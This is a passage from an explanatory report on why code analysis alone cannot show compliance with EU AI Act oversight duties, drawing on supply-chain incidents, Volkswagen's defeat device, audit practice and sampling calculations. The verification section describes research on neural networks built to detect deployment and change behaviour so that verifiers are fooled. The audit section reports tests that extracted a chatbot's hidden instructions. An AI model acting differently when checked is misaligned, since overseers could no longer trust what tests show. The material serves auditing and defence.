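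Statistical tests compare the file with a benchmark. If recent immigrants made up 6% of the lender's applicants last year, their 2% share in file A would be far too low to be due to chance, because the margin of error on that share is only about 0.3 percentage points. But the test depends on a suitable benchmark. Last year's applicants would be a poor benchmark if the lender were about to expand into another country, and they don't include people who never applied because they expected to be refused.

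To check the labels, the provider can draw a random sample and compare its labels with the original loan documents. If 10 of 200 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of about 3 percentage points. Reviewers can make mistakes too. Yang and colleagues corrected their own labels for 7 of their 100 notebooks, and they rechecked only those where their labels disagreed with the analyser. A random sample of 200 from file A would include only about four recent immigrants, so the provider would need to sample that group separately to estimate the error rate of its labels.

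## Whether the analysed code is what runs

An analyser's findings about the lender's system apply only to the files it was given. The program that scores applicants runs on the lender's servers and can differ from those files, even if nobody intends it to.

### From the repository to the server

The software company keeps its source code in a repository, which records every version. If the company scanned version 4.2 in March and the lender installed version 4.3 in May, the scan describes a program the lender isn't running. The same is true if a programmer fixes an urgent fault directly on the server and forgets to copy the fix into the repository.

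Much of the program's code is in other people's libraries. The repository often contains only a list of these libraries, and the list may accept any recent version, so the program gets the newest one available at installation. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that with some technologies the same line of code can have "radically different meanings" depending on the version of a single dependency. The company can prevent unexpected version changes by listing exact versions with their hashes, but the analyser still needs the libraries' code or assumptions about what it does.

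Next, a build server turns the source code into the files that the lender installs. In an attack that became public in December 2020, intruders planted a program on the build server of SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software. Whenever the server built the product, the program swapped one source file for a copy with a back door and restored the original afterwards. A scan of the repository would not have found the back door. SolarWinds signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers as a genuine update.

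The installed program then reads its configuration, which includes the log level and retention period as well as feature flags. A feature flag turns part of a program on or off without a new release:

```python
if flags["fast_decline"] and score < 450:
    send_letter(application, approved=False)
else:
    send_to_officer(application, score)
```

Companies often test a feature by turning on its flag for only some users. If `fast_decline` is on for 5% of applicants, a loan officer can handle one application while the program alone handles another with the same score on the same day. As with the `approval_required` setting, the code contains both routes, and only the live settings determine who gets which.

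The model's learned parameters, or weights, are usually stored separately from the code. The provider can retrain the model every month and replace this file without changing any code. If the system also uses another company's language model to summarise applications, the lender doesn't have that model's file. Barthe (2018), in *Facets of Software Doping*, notes that users have little or no control over how software executes when it runs remotely. The supplier could replace the model without any change to the line of code that calls it. Some suppliers let customers request a dated version of a model, which helps, but the lender has to trust that the supplier provides that version.

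### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a technician failed to install new code on one server. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. To take part in a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, where the flag still started Power Peg.

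Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. So the eighth server kept sending orders after it should have stopped. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This started Power Peg on those servers too. If they had known which version each server was running, they would have had good reason to begin with the eighth server.

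A scan of the new source code, even a perfect one, would have missed the facts that mattered:

| Fact | Where Knight could have found it |
|---|---|
| One server still had the old code | A comparison of the files on all eight servers |
| The flag started Power Peg there | The old code, plus a record of which server had it |
| Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete | The old code, or a test of it |
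| Nobody had checked the technician's work | Installation procedures and staff interviews |
| 97 automated emails that morning mentioned a Power Peg error | The inboxes of the staff who received them |

Static analysis could still have helped if Knight had run it on the code on the eighth server. It could have found that the flag led to Power Peg and that nothing in Power Peg counted completed trades. But someone would have needed a reason to analyse code that Knight believed it had replaced. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the losses.

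Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls the year before, mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. The staff did not consider what would happen if the order-sending program itself malfunctioned. Knight settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

### The Volkswagen emissions software

Knight's mismatch was an accident. Volkswagen deliberately made its cars behave differently in official tests, and static analysis later helped to show how.

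Observing a system in operation can also give the wrong answer if the system can detect that it is being tested. Regulators measured emissions by running a car on rollers at speeds set out in a published schedule. Volkswagen's engine software detected when a car was following such a schedule and reduced some emission controls at other times, when some cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015, after the cars had passed the tests for years, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using this software, known as a defeat device.

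In 2017, Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, analysed these cars' firmware, the software installed on the engine's control unit. Bosch wrote the code, and carmakers adapted it to each model by setting numerical calibration values. The part that detected tests was called "acoustic condition", so a scanner that looked for suspicious names would not have flagged it.

The firmware contained pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distances consistent with a particular test cycle at each moment of a drive. If the distance the car had travelled fell outside these limits, the firmware ruled out that test. Once it had ruled out every test, it switched to normal driving mode.

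The researchers built an analyser, CurveDiff, to find this pattern. It looked for two curve lookups that used the same time value and whose results were both used in a distance check. It then read the curves from the firmware and compared them with the official test cycles. CurveDiff completed its analysis of 924 of 963 firmware images and found a potential defeat device in 406 of those 924 (44%). It averaged less than two minutes per image. In at least 247 of the 406, the researchers confirmed that the result of the test detection changed the settings for recirculating exhaust gas, one of the main ways to reduce nitrogen oxides.

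These results are strong evidence for static analysis. It exposed behaviour that official tests had missed, across hundreds of software versions and without anyone driving a car. However, CurveDiff analysed the files that Volkswagen distributed for its cars rather than Bosch's source code, so it had the calibration values as well as the instructions. Those values determined whether the same kind of code had a working test profile. At least one profile was active in 333 images, but in the other 73, all the curves had values that ruled out every test from the start.

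The researchers also needed to know the official test cycles. Without them, the curves would have been just limits on distance over time. They designed CurveDiff after studying Volkswagen's device by hand, so it finds devices of that type. The Fiat 500X had a simpler device, which the researchers discovered by reading the car's technical documentation and firmware. This device cleaned a nitrogen oxide trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about as long as an official test takes. CurveDiff would miss it because the device uses a timer instead of curves.

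### Checking for doped software

In *Is your software on dope?*, D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) call such practices software doping and formally define "clean" and "doped" programs. One definition starts from an agreed standard, such as the official test cycle. A car is clean if its emissions stay close to the standard result whenever somebody drives it almost, but not exactly, as in the test. An inspector can check this by varying the drive a little, without access to the code.

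Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, adapt this idea to systems that judge people. For a program P and two inputs a and b, their condition is:

```
distance between P(a) and P(b)  ≤  f(distance between a and b)
```

Similar people should get similar results, and the function f sets how much their results may differ. Suppose the lender allows a difference of 10 points for every €1,000 of annual income. An applicant who earns €30,000 scores 590. A monitoring program tests slightly altered copies of her application and finds that with an income of €30,500 she would score 650. The gap is 60 points when only 5 are allowed, so the monitor flags her case for the loan officer.

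This could help an officer with hundreds of cases a day, who would otherwise have to find such oddities herself. The monitor also tests the model that is actually running, whatever its weights are. It looks for violations with a guided random search over trial inputs, so it may miss some. The lender also has to choose the distances, and a bad choice can hide unfair treatment. For example, if the lender defines applicants from different postcodes as very dissimilar, the monitor won't flag a large difference in their scores. An officer may also pay less attention to the cases the monitor doesn't flag.

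### Why source analysis misses learned behaviour

A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, then repeats this many times. Here is one such step, with income and debts in tens of thousands of euros:

```python
score = max(0, w1 * income + w2 * debts)
```

For an applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 1, the weights `w1 = 2` and `w2 = -1` give a score of 5. With `w1 = -1` and `w2 = 2`, the same line gives 0, and people with more debt now score higher. An analyser that reads only the code will reach the same conclusions about a careful model and a discriminatory one. This is also true of real networks, which may have millions of weights or more. Kroll and colleagues make this point about machine learning in general, where the source code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned.

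Formal verification of neural networks addresses this by analysing the weights together with the code. A user specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the output, for example that an applicant's score stays above 600 for any income between €30,000 and €31,000 if her other details stay the same. The tool calculates limits on every intermediate value, much as abstract interpretation does for ordinary programs, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose. The leading tools can prove such conditions for some networks with millions of weights, usually over small ranges of inputs, so they may be able to handle a small scoring model. They can't yet prove comparable guarantees about the general behaviour of a large language model, and nobody has written a formal condition for "a fair summary of this application".

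Even a successful proof may not apply to the model in use. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the precision and order of the operations, which vary between machines. In 2025, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detected these differences and changed their behaviour in deployment. The networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested. Volkswagen's firmware worked in a similar way, but it detected an emissions test rather than the machine it was running on.

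### Proving which rule was used

Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to resolve doubts about an automated decision. Most people can't read source code, and experts often fail to predict from it what a program will do. Disclosure can also expose trade secrets and private data, or help people game the system. However much a lender publishes, an applicant can still wonder whether it used the published rule in her case.

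Verification is harder when the code makes random choices. Suppose a lender picks some applications at random for a second review. The code could be fair, but an employee could run it repeatedly until it picked the applications he wanted. Nobody could tell from the code, because any of the results could have come from an honest run.

Kroll and colleagues propose building systems whose operators can prove that a fixed procedure was followed. One of their tools is the cryptographic commitment. A lender, for example, computes a short string of characters from its scoring model and a secret key, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the model from it. If a court later orders the lender to reveal the model and the key, anyone can check whether they match the published string, so the lender can't substitute a different model.

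The lender can also commit to each applicant's data and score. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Here, the statement is that the committed model, applied to the committed data, gives the committed score. An applicant can check the proof without seeing the model, and so confirm that the lender didn't score her with a harsher model than the one it committed to. A proof can also show that the model has a certain property, such as that the score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. For random choices, the lender can commit in advance to part of the starting value that determines them, and combine it with a number from the applicant so that neither side controls the result.

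This ties the rule to an individual decision, which source analysis can't do. Designers have to plan for it from the start, though, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be inefficient for some applications. The proof also assumes that the input is right. If someone typed an income of €13,000 instead of €31,000, the lender can still prove that it applied the rule correctly to the figure entered. The proof covers only the score, and the loan officer may approve or reject the application for her own reasons.

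Kroll and colleagues don't claim that following a rule makes the rule good or lawful. A lender that consistently applied a discriminatory model could pass every check on its procedure.

### Reproducible builds and attestation

More widely used techniques can connect the lender's running program to the analysed source code. They cover different steps between the repository and the server.

A build is reproducible if anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets identical files. An auditor could build the lender's program on a separate computer and compare hashes with the installed version. This would have exposed the SolarWinds back door, because a clean computer would have produced different files. Ordinary builds often fail the comparison for harmless reasons, such as a recorded build time. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has removed enough of these differences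 to make well over 90% of its packages reproducible in its own tests. Outsiders can seldom check commercial software this way, partly because they don't have the source code. Training is harder to reproduce than a build, since small differences in rounding can lead to different weights, so an auditor would normally compare the hash of the weights file instead.

Attestation is signed evidence of which code was built or is running, and where. For builds, this evidence is signed provenance, a statement from the build service that it produced a file with a certain hash from a certain version of the source. SLSA, an industry framework, has three levels of provenance. The first requires that provenance exists, the second that a hosted build service signs it, and the third that the service also protects the signing key from the build jobs it runs. The code host GitHub has offered signed provenance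 since 2024, and the main public libraries of Python and JavaScript packages also support it. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of a tool for signing model files. Signed provenance is only as reliable as the build service, because an intruder who controls the service may be able to get a valid signature on a false statement.

Hardware attestation checks the running program. As a server starts, its processor calculates hashes of the software it loads and signs them with a key that depends on a secret inside the chip. The lender, or an outside inspector, compares these hashes with those of the approved build. If Knight had required this check on all eight servers, it would have shown a mismatch on the eighth before the market opened.

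Intel, AMD and Nvidia all make chips with this feature, and large cloud companies rent them out. Apple uses the method for Private Cloud Compute, its service for processing AI requests from iPhones. The phones send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Most business software runs without this check. The hashes also cover only what the designers chose to include, so if the program fetches its feature flags or weights after it starts, someone can change them without changing the hashes.

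The protection is weaker against people who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to monitor traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys that let them forge attestations for Intel's system. The chipmakers don't promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, which is a problem for inspectors because the company under inspection may own the server.

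With all of these techniques, the lender could show that the program on its servers came from the exact source code that the analyser read. But if that source code was the version in which `require_approval` exists but is never called, applicants would still get letters that no loan officer had approved, even if the build was reproducible, the provenance valid and the server's hashes correct.

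## How assurance practice combines code analysis with other evidence

Even a proof about the running program covers only part of a duty such as human oversight. Aviation engineers, auditors and safety engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. They treat a code analysis result as one piece of evidence among others, and they have rules about which other evidence it can replace.

### Aviation software

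Regulators such as the US Federal Aviation Administration accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the industry body RTCA, as a way to meet the software requirements for certifying an aircraft. The standard sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a failure could have. The manufacturer must meet 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could cause a catastrophe, and none at level E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

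The objectives cover all of development. Engineers write down the requirements and trace each one to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Reviewers examine the requirements, design and code. For 30 of the level A objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it. The manufacturer also keeps records of versions, changes and reported problems, and its quality staff check that the engineers followed their plans.

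Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code. They then measure coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. If some lines never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the lines shouldn't be there. For example, the retry branch in the lender's program sends a saved draft after a crash. A test of the rule "an officer approves every letter" would submit an application, answer as the officer and check what goes out. It would never run the retry branch, so the coverage report would list those lines as not run, and someone would have to explain them.

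Level A has the strictest coverage rule. If a decision in the code combines several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For `if amount > 50000 and new_customer`, three tests are enough: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false.

A supplement, DO-333, sets out when formal analysis may replace some of the reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and the engineers must state and justify every assumption. If they analyse source code, they must also show that their results still hold for the compiled program. Since there may be no test runs to measure coverage, they must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unexplained code. Some tests on the aircraft's computer remain compulsory, because a proof about source code doesn't show how the program behaves on that hardware.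 Airbus used theorem proving to replace tests of small units of code.

The AI Act scanners would not meet these conditions because their developers don't claim they are sound. The search for a route around an approval gate comes closer to meeting them, if the control-flow graph is complete and someone justifies that assumption.

DO-178C works well partly because engineers have written requirements to check the software against, but it offers less protection if a requirement is wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor and had assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. Checking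 the code against its specification would not have exposed this assumption about human oversight.

### Design and operation in service audits

A company that handles other firms' data often has to convince those firms that its controls work. In the US, it can hire a certified public accountant (CPA) to examine the controls and issue a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. CPAs have offered these examinations since 2011 under the standards of their professional body, the AICPA, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. A SOC 2 report covers security controls and, if the company chooses, controls over related matters such as availability and privacy.

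A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers their operating effectiveness, meaning whether they worked in practice over a period, often six or twelve months.

For example, a control over the lender's logs might require a manager to approve any change to the retention period. For a Type I report dated 31 March, the auditor would read the procedure and check that it is in place. For a Type II report covering April to September, the auditor would obtain a list of all changes made in those months, pick a sample and ask for the record of the manager's approval of each. If two approvals were missing, the auditor would list them as exceptions in the report, even if the procedure was sound.

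Static analysis mostly provides evidence of design. It can contribute to a Type II report if the control is automatic, because a program that refuses unapproved letters will keep doing so unless something changes. Auditors therefore often test an automatic control only once or a few times, then examine how the company manages software changes to establish that nobody altered the control during the period. This approach would suit the lender's approval gate, but the auditor would need evidence from many applications to test the officer's review, because her attention can vary from one to the next.

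A SOC 2 report also has gaps. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, recommends that customers ask which systems the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. The lender's provider could have an excellent report that doesn't cover the scoring service.

SOC 2 was not designed around the AI Act either. In October 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company were developing a certification for AI systems and agents. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of these systems' business risks. It is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

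### The Delve allegations

Software now collects much of the evidence for these audits, and a 2026 dispute over Delve, a US start-up that automates compliance work, raised the question of how far customers can trust the result. Delve reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), and claims more than 1,700 customers.

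In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former customer accused Delve of faking compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the company produced fake evidence, wrote conclusions for audit firms that then approved them without proper checks, and skipped major requirements while telling clients they had achieved full compliance. Delve denies the allegations. Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026), an article about another compliance company, refers to them only as allegations.

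Delve stated in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not issue reports. It said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that the pre-filled policies and board minutes in its software are templates that customers must review and complete. In a later statement, its chief executive blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought the service under false pretences. He also conceded that "we grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", as Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reported. He offered customers free repeat audits and a new network of auditors. The start-up investor Y Combinator parted ways with Delve.

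Whoever is right about Delve, the dispute over templates concerns a real weakness of automated evidence. A tool that checks only whether a folder contains board minutes will accept an unedited template as readily as a record of an actual meeting. The scanner that accepts an unused function called `require_approval` has the same weakness. An automated check is more convincing when it reads the fact itself, such as the live retention setting, than when it reads a document describing it.

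Delve's own account also describes customers editing a draft report before the auditors test the controls. This need not be improper, because a company's management is responsible for describing its system in a SOC 2 report. But the auditor's tests and conclusions should depend on what the auditor finds.

In April 2026 the AICPA warned of risks to auditors' independence when they enter business arrangements with suppliers of compliance tools, according to *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), an article by the accounting firm Plante Moran. An AICPA vice president said in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" without applying professional judgement. The business magazine Raconteur similarly advised buyers of tools marketed as "EU AI Act ready" to test suppliers'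 claims. The lender could do this with little effort by picking one control from a report and asking to see the original records behind it.

### An assurance case for the lender

Safety engineers often set out their evidence in an assurance case, which links a claim about a system to the evidence for it through a stated argument. The method is common in fields such as defence, railways and nuclear power. A short one for oversight at the lender might look like this:

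```
CLAIM       Loan officers can effectively oversee the scoring system.

ARGUMENT    The claim holds if all five of these statements are true.

1  No letter goes out unless an officer has approved that letter.
   Evidence: search of all routes in version 4.3; list of accounts
   that can use the mail service
2  Version 4.3 runs on every server with approval switched on.
   Evidence: attestation; daily copy of the live settings
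3  The officer sees the applicant's details and can override the score.
   Evidence: data-flow analysis of the screen; trial overrides
4  Officers have at least ten minutes for each application.
   Evidence: staff rosters; daily case numbers
5  Officers correct at least 80% of wrong scores.
   Evidence: test applications with known errors

ASSUMPTION  The test applications are as hard to judge as real ones.
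```

Code analysis provides evidence for the first and third statements but not for the fourth and fifth. The claim requires all five to be true, so stronger evidence for the first can't make up for the fourth being false. Confidence in the claim also falls as the number of required statements grows. If each is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

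The layout makes the argument easier to challenge. A critic could object that officers recognise the test applications, or that an administrator can send letters from the mail service's website. The critic could also ask why correcting 80% of wrong scores counts as effective, since the Act doesn't set a figure. The lender would have to justify the 80% threshold on other grounds, such as the harm a wrong refusal causes.

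An assurance case can still become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The lender could make the same error by collecting only evidence that supports its claim. One protection is to ask someone outside the project to look for counter-evidence.

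### Evidence while an agent runs

The lender's argument is harder to complete if an AI agent chooses its own steps. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that nobody can fully verify an agent's behaviour in advance, because it may follow a different path each time it performs the same task. Many violations also depend on the order of actions. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send outside emails, but sending an email after reading the database may leak data.

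Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy engine outside the agent that examines each action before it runs. It receives the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation, and estimates the probability of a violation. Ordinary access control is a special case that ignores the earlier steps. The engine can call for human approval, among other responses, but Kaptein and colleagues warn that approval alone is inadequate because there may be too many requests to review properly, or a violation may have happened before the agent reaches the approval step.

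The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments. Its argument against advance verification is also weaker for simple rules. For example, if an approval check is built into the function that sends letters, an analyser can prove in advance that the rule holds. For rules about sequences, static analysis can show that every tool call goes through the policy engine, and the engine's decision records would then show what it allowed.

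### Governance-as-Code

*Governance-as-Code*, which includes the checks on suppliers' training summaries, is one of the more complete attempts to gather such evidence automatically for the AI Act. Paul and Nandy divide its 43 criteria among three stages. Fifteen are checked before deployment and cover data origin and the risk register. Another 14 set the robustness and bias tests that a new version must pass before it goes live. The last 14 cover oversight and logging during operation. Each check returns a pass or a fail and stores a record linked to the relevant article of the Act.

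Where the Act is vague, the company declares a number and gives reasons for it. For example, the required success rate in tests of robustness is:

```
required rate = the higher of
    (a) a minimum for the field
    (b) the rate the provider claimed, minus a declared tolerance
```

If the minimum is 90% and the tolerance is 3 points, a provider that claims 97% needs to reach 94%, and one that claims 92% needs to reach only 90%. An inspector can see and challenge every input. But a provider can lower its target to as little as the minimum by claiming less.

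Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two systems. The first was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and answered 12,000 queries a day. They classified it as high-risk under the Act's rule on creditworthiness. A manual audit by legal and engineering experts had confirmed eight problems, and the framework found all eight. The manual audit took 72 hours of work, while the framework took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures it had flagged.

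The table sorts the eight problems by the evidence needed to find them. Paul and Nandy did not sort them this way, and some of the placements are debatable.

| Problem in the chatbot | Main evidence needed | Visible in source code alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The team rebuilt the document collection without reassessing the system, and invented answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% | Records of the rebuilds and repeated tests | No |
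| The log left out the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are | The logging code | Yes |
| Staff reviewed only 50 of the 12,000 daily answers | Review records | No |
| Nobody had tested resistance to attacks; in new tests, 23% of attempts extracted the hidden instructions and 8% obtained prohibited advice | Test records and new tests | No |
| The 42,000 examples used for further training had no record of who labelled them, and a third came from a contractor with no documented quality process | The dataset and its documentation | No |
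| Nobody had tested for bias; in new tests, three of eight measured features of the answers varied with the user's apparent background | Test records and new tests | No |
| The register of 14 risks left out an ability the model had gained in further training | The register and tests of the model | No |
| Three edits to the model's instructions triggered no compliance review | Version history and review records | Partly |

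Only the missing log field is clearly visible in the source code. The three edits would be a second such case if the repository also contained the code that should have triggered a review, but someone might have reviewed them by email. The framework found the other six because it also used datasets, records and tests of the running system.

The second system wrote 3,500 marketing texts a day, and the framework reproduced all four findings of the system's manual audit. Two of these were that the texts carried no machine-readable mark showing that an AI had written them, and that a safety filter stopped 99.2% of openly harmful texts but let through 34% of subtly misleading claims. A scan of the source code might have shown that the mark was missing, but measuring the filter's failures required tests.

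The framework saved an impressive 54 hours on the chatbot, mostly by collecting evidence faster, but people still had to judge the results. Paul and Nandy don't say how long it takes to write the criteria and adapt them to a company's systems. They also don't report how many false alarms the framework raised, or whether they settled on the criteria before they knew what the manual auditors had found.

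Paul and Nandy acknowledge several limits. Two systems are a small sample, and the failures they report depend on their own reading of the Act. The attack tests cover only the attacks on their list, and the bias tests will miss any bias that their eight measures don't capture. The framework also assumes that someone has already decided correctly whether a system is high-risk. It leaves out the organisational duties of quality management, the conformity assessment procedure and registration. They also warn that a pass covers only the criteria in the code and could create misplaced confidence.

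### Are 50 reviews a day enough?

The finding about the 50 reviews turns a question about oversight into a calculation. The framework has three forms of oversight. For irreversible actions, the program waits for a person's approval. For moderately risky but reversible actions, it acts at once and a person reviews the case later. For all other actions, people review a sample.

Paul and Nandy calculated the sample needed to detect "a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence" and concluded that 50 reviews out of 12,000 was far short. They don't publish the required number. On the simplest reading, the aim is to see at least one faulty answer if 5% of all answers are faulty. The chance of this in a random sample of n answers is:

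```
chance = 1 − 0.95^n

50 reviews:   1 − 0.95^50 = 92%
59 reviews:   1 − 0.95^59 = 95%
```

So 50 reviews a day are only nine short of the target. It hardly matters that they make up just 0.4% of the answers, because the chance depends almost entirely on the number of reviews.

The team may have wanted to estimate the share of faulty answers instead, which takes more reviews. The required number depends on the true share, p, and the margin of error:

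```
n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

p = 50%, margin 5 points:      385 reviews
p = 5%,  margin 5 points:       73 reviews
p = 5%,  margin 1 point:     1,825 reviews
```

If the team has no idea what the share is, it has to plan for the worst case of 50%, which takes about 370 to 385 reviews for a margin of 5 points. The lower figure allows for there being only 12,000 answers in a day. Either way, 50 reviews are far too few. If the share is probably near 5%, 73 reviews give the same margin, but a range of 0% to 10% isn't very useful. The team could also combine a week's 350 reviews, which would give a margin of about 2.3 points around 5%, although a fault that began on Friday might not show up clearly.

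These figures assume that the reviewers recognise every faulty answer, but experiments on human reviewers suggest this is unlikely. If they recognise half, the chance of noticing at least one faulty answer in 50 reviews falls from 92% to 72%, and reaching 95% takes 119 reviews. The sample must also be random, because 50 answers from the first hour of the morning could miss a problem that affects only evening users.

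A third possible aim is to stop faulty answers from reaching people. At a fault rate of 5%, the chatbot gives 600 faulty answers a day, and 50 reviews would catch two or three of them. Even 59 or 385 reviews would miss nearly all of them. If wrong advice could cause serious harm, the company needs another safeguard, such as approving answers before they go out, rather than a larger sample. An auditor should therefore ask what the reviews are for before deciding whether there are enough of them.

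### Continuous assessment and missing standards

The chatbot's rising error rate shows why a single audit before release may not be enough. Its document collection changed while the model stayed the same. Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider needs a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, and Paul and Nandy doubt that rebuilding a document collection would count as one.

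In 2026 the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 008, a specification for conformity assessment based on continuous auditing. Measurements are repeated while a system is in use, so that the evidence stays up to date. According to Paul and Nandy, the specification doesn't define which changes to a language-model system should trigger a new assessment. Their framework proposes such triggers and, depending on the change, requires automatic tests within four hours, human review within 48 hours or a full new assessment. The lender could likewise repeat its approval-gate analysis after every code change and its bias tests after every retraining.

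TS 104 008 is not a harmonised standard. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system is presumed to meet the requirements a harmonised standard covers if its provider follows that standard and the European Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in 2023, but the work fell behind schedule. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was on quality management. Paul and Nandy still rely mainly on expert judgement to set their framework's thresholds, and they plan to adopt the numbers and methods in harmonised standards as these become available.

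Good standards would make code analysis more useful. If a standard listed the events and fields that a credit-scoring log must contain, every toolmaker could check for the same ones. Today each company has to write its own list. A standard could also specify how to test officers, but a code analyser could not carry out the test.

### When authorities can see source code

Until then, providers will do most code analysis themselves. The Act lets the provider of a credit-scoring system carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can investigate later, but the Act restricts their access to source code.

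Under Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, an authority requesting a high-risk system's source code must give reasons and meet two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted testing, auditing and other checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Authorities can get other evidence more easily, since Article 74(12) gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and limited to what they need for their tasks. Confidentiality rules protect what they obtain.

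An inquiry into the lender's retry fault could begin with an applicant's complaint that she was rejected before any officer had seen her case. The authority asks for the technical documentation, which describes the approval gate. It then submits trial applications, and the system waits for an officer every time because the testers don't make it crash at the point that triggers the fault. The log doesn't record officers' identities, so it can't show whether one saw her case. The authority now has a strong case that these checks are insufficient, and an analyser could find the faulty route in the code within seconds.

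The restriction protects trade secrets and often does little harm, since tests and records are better evidence for most duties. It is less suited to rare faults, for which reading the code may be the quickest and most reliable check. A provider can still volunteer its code or an analysis report. The authority would then need to know which version the tool analysed, what assumptions the analysis relied on, and whether that version was running when the applicant got her letter.

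### Evidence for each duty

The table applies only when the tool has the complete code for the routes in question and someone has defined the relevant events, fields and actions. In the table, "prove" means to show by a sound analysis. A tool's warning refutes a claim only after someone has confirmed that the program can take the reported route.

| Duty | What code analysis can prove | What it can refute | Other evidence needed |
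|---|---|---|---|
| Govern training and test data (Article 10) | A specified check runs before training starts | The claim that test data stayed separate from training data | The datasets, records of their origin, comparison with future applicants, checks of labels |
| Be able to log relevant events (Article 12) | Every route from a listed event calls the log and supplies the listed fields | The claim that the log covers an event or field that the code leaves out | A risk assessment to choose the events, live log settings, trial entries |
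| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | The program itself never deletes entries | The claim that the planned retention period is long enough, if the configuration file sets a shorter one | Live storage settings, access lists, retrieval of an old entry |
| Obtain approval before an action, where the provider chose this measure (Article 14) | No route in the program reaches the action without a "yes" for that case | The claim that approval is always required | Attestation, live settings, other ways to perform the action, control of officers' accounts |
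| Enable people to override or stop the system (Article 14) | An override leads to the intended change in the program | The claim that the control works, if it is connected to nothing | Trials on the live system, user permissions, a judgement on whether the stopped state is safe |
| Enable people to understand outputs and resist automation bias (Article 14) | The screen receives specified information | The claim that the officer sees information which never reaches the screen | Tests of officers with correct and incorrect scores |
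| Assign competent overseers with authority and support (Article 26) | Nothing about the people | Almost nothing, except a claim about permissions written into the code | Training results, workloads, incentives, interviews, observation |
| Keep input data relevant and representative, where the deployer controls it (Article 26) | The program applies specified checks to its inputs | The claim that the system doesn't use a certain field or source | Samples of real inputs, versions of retrieved documents, knowledge of the applicants |
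| Monitor the system and report risks (Article 26) | Specified conditions trigger an alert in the program | The claim that the program raises an alert for a condition it ignores | Alert records, staff responses, reports to the provider and authorities |
| Use personal data lawfully (GDPR) | Listed data doesn't reach listed destinations through the analysed code | The claim that certain data never goes to a certain recipient | Purposes, valid consent or another legal basis, contracts, deletion from backups |
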